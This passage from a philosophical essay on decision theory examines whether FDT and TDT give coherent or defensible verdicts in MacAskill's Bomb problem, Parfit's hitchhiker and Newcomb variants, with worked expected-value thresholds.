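In Bomb, described earlier, the agent must either pay $100 to take Right or take Left and burn to death. In MacAskill's full version, the predictor made her forecast by running a simulation and left a note saying that she expected Right. FDT still recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have done so too and there would be no bomb.

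MacAskill thinks this verdict breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in and what each option will bring her should choose the option with the highest utility. Some would object that nobody should be completely certain of such things, but he answers that a similar principle would cover near certainty.

MacAskill leaves out an important detail, which a commenter asks about: what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, which was free and safe. A real agent who sees a bomb can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake, and she should take Right. The commenter says that UDT agrees. FDT also recommends Right, because the predictor never simulated her response to a visible bomb. FDT recommends Left only if the simulation also saw the bomb and the note, so MacAskill's objection depends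 on that version. A reader could therefore mistake a gap in the description of the problem for a fault in the theory.

The objection also requires the linkage, q, to be very high. Suppose avoiding the fire is worth $10,000,000 to the agent, and the predictor puts a bomb in Left whenever the simulation fails to follow her output. Left then costs her (1 − q) × $10,000,000 on average, and Right costs $100. FDT therefore recommends Left only if q is above 0.99999, compared with a threshold of 0.001 for one-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem.

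An exact simulation with a tiny chance of error easily passes this test, but a predictor who used another method might not, no matter how good her record is. If Bentham's Bulldog assumed an inexact simulation in Bomb, as he does in Newcomb's problem, Bomb would no longer be a counterexample.

In another case from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes the agent only if a simulation indicates that, thirty years later, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The forecast is 99.9% accurate. He says FDT requires her to cut off the leg. But he describes the simulation only as highly correlated with her, so by his own standard FDT should have no verdict.

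This example is still a harder case for FDT than Bomb. If waking up is worth ten times as much to her as keeping her leg, FDT recommends the cut at any linkage above 0.1, whatever the predictor does when the simulation fails to follow her output. FDT would therefore give the verdict he finds crazy under a wide range of completions.

### Whether timeless decision theory takes the bomb

These objections concern FDT, which doesn't rule out the worlds without a bomb before it chooses. TDT updates on what the agent sees before choosing, and Yudkowsky's paper predates Bomb by nine years. TDT's verdict depends on whether the agent holds fixed what she sees when she compares her options, which is also the unanswered question in Parfit's hitchhiker. If she does, Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100, so she takes Right, as CDT and EDT agents do. If she instead lets everything that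 depends on her output change, then when she supposes that her output is "Left", there is probably no bomb, so she takes Left.

On the second reading, her verdict can depend on how sure she was beforehand that she would take Left. If she was already certain, she can infer from the bomb that the simulation returned the wrong answer. That error doesn't depend on her output, so she holds it fixed and should take Right, because she would burn if she took Left. If she had any ordinary doubt about what she would do, her own output being "Right" would be a much more likely explanation for the bomb than a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, and she would take Left. If burning costs her $10,000,000, she switches to Right only if her prior chance of not taking Left was below about one in ten billion billion. An FDT agent never switches, because she doesn't update on seeing the bomb.

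In a comment thread under *Rationality Quotes* (2011), one commenter suggests that TDT can safely suppose different decisions because the agent doesn't yet know which one she will make. The commenter later doubts that this works for transparent Newcomb or Parfit's hitchhiker, where the predictor's behaviour can reveal her decision in advance. The same doubt applies to Bomb, where the note tells her that she will almost certainly take Right.

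So TDT has no agreed verdict in Bomb, and the case isn't a counterexample to the theory as written. But its supporters can't simply choose the reading that keeps the agent alive, because an agent who holds fixed what she sees also refuses to pay the driver once she is safe in town, and Yudkowsky listed the hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves. A commenter on MacAskill's essay notes that paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Anyone who wants TDT to recommend both paying the driver and avoiding the bomb needs a rule that treats the two observations differently, even though each depends on a forecast of the agent's output.

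### A version of the charge that holds together

MacAskill's own conclusion points to a better formulation. He thinks that major work might solve the problems about which processes depend on which, but that FDT "in any form" would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs. In terms of the model, the completions disagree about many predictors but all agree on Left in the version of Bomb where an exact simulation sees the bomb. A critic can then say, without contradiction:

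- FDT has no verdict in many problems where a predictor only partly resembles the agent.
- In some problems where every completion agrees, the verdict is wrong.

To adopt this version, Bentham's Bulldog would have to give up the claim that FDT has no content, and MacAskill the claim that the agent's algorithm is a matter of interpretation even when a predictor simulates her. If MacAskill's claim were true, FDT's verdict in Bomb would be a matter of interpretation too.

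Demski, who defends Left, makes the repair easier by pointing out that his analysis of Bomb doesn't rely on exotic counterfactuals. One can draw the problem as a single-player game tree, with the predictor's possible error as a chance event, and compare complete plans by their expected value at the start. The plan of taking Left has the higher expected value. A critic who uses this analysis can say exactly what the updateless theories recommend before arguing that they are wrong.

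That argument still has to be made. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and says the bet was irrational. Another commenter suspects that the horror of the example distorts people's judgement, since most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death. They suggest replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps raising the error rate.

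Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Planning to take Left costs $10 on average, while planning to take Right costs $100. But an agent who sees the fine in Left must still choose between losing $1,000 by taking Left and losing $100 by taking Right. The objection is no longer horrifying, but the conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs remains.

Schwarz thinks an agent would be insane not to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, but he admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises. Bomb is probably more persuasive than his example because the loss is much greater, but it relies on the same kind of judgement.

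### The same test for defenders

Supporters of FDT often say that it outperforms CDT. That claim also requires FDT to give verdicts. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* leaves it to professional decision theorists to answer the charge that FDT isn't well defined, and then argues that FDT wins.

This is consistent for the problems the post starts with. If the predictor simulates the agent perfectly, every way of completing FDT recommends one-boxing and yields $1,000,000, while a CDT agent who is sure she isn't the simulation gets $1,000. The post also pairs Newcomb's Revenge, in which two-boxers in the original problem find an extra million, with "Newcomb's Apology", which rewards one-boxers instead. An FDT agent gets $1,000 in Newcomb's Revenge and $1,001,000 in Newcomb's Apology, and a CDT agent gets the reverse. If the two problems are equally likely, they cancel out and FDT keeps its lead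 from Newcomb's problem. Someone could dispute the equal weights, but the gaps in FDT don't affect the scores.

A defender must also specify how she measures performance. Agents who plan to take Left in Bomb do better on average than those who plan to take Right, but among agents who see the bomb, CDT's followers survive and FDT's don't. Bentham's Bulldog adds that EDT's followers would be the healthiest group in the smoking lesion case, because fewer of them smoke and so fewer have the lesion. That assumes the lesion influences which of them smoke, and the correlation would disappear if they all abstained. Demski's measure, the expected value of a plan at the start, is clear enough for single-player game trees, but a causal decision theorist doesn't have to adopt it.

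The claim is weakest when it is applied to ordinary people instead of perfect simulators. The post argues that FDT does better in real life because people constantly decide whether to trust one another, with Parfit's hitchhiker as the main example. A commenter objects that an FDT agent wouldn't pay a human driver, because the driver reads facial expressions and doesn't run the hitchhiker's algorithm.

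The stakes matter here. Suppose that the driver's decision follows the hitchhiker's output with probability q and that she otherwise gives the lift anyway. If the lift is worth $1,000,000 and costs $100, FDT recommends paying when q is above 0.0001. The defender then has a good case, because almost any real dependence on the hitchhiker's reasoning is enough. If the lift is worth only $150, q must be above two thirds. Completions of FDT can differ on whether a perceptive stranger's decision depends that strongly on the hitchhiker's output, and until someone chooses between them, FDT gives no recommendation in this case to compare with CDT's.
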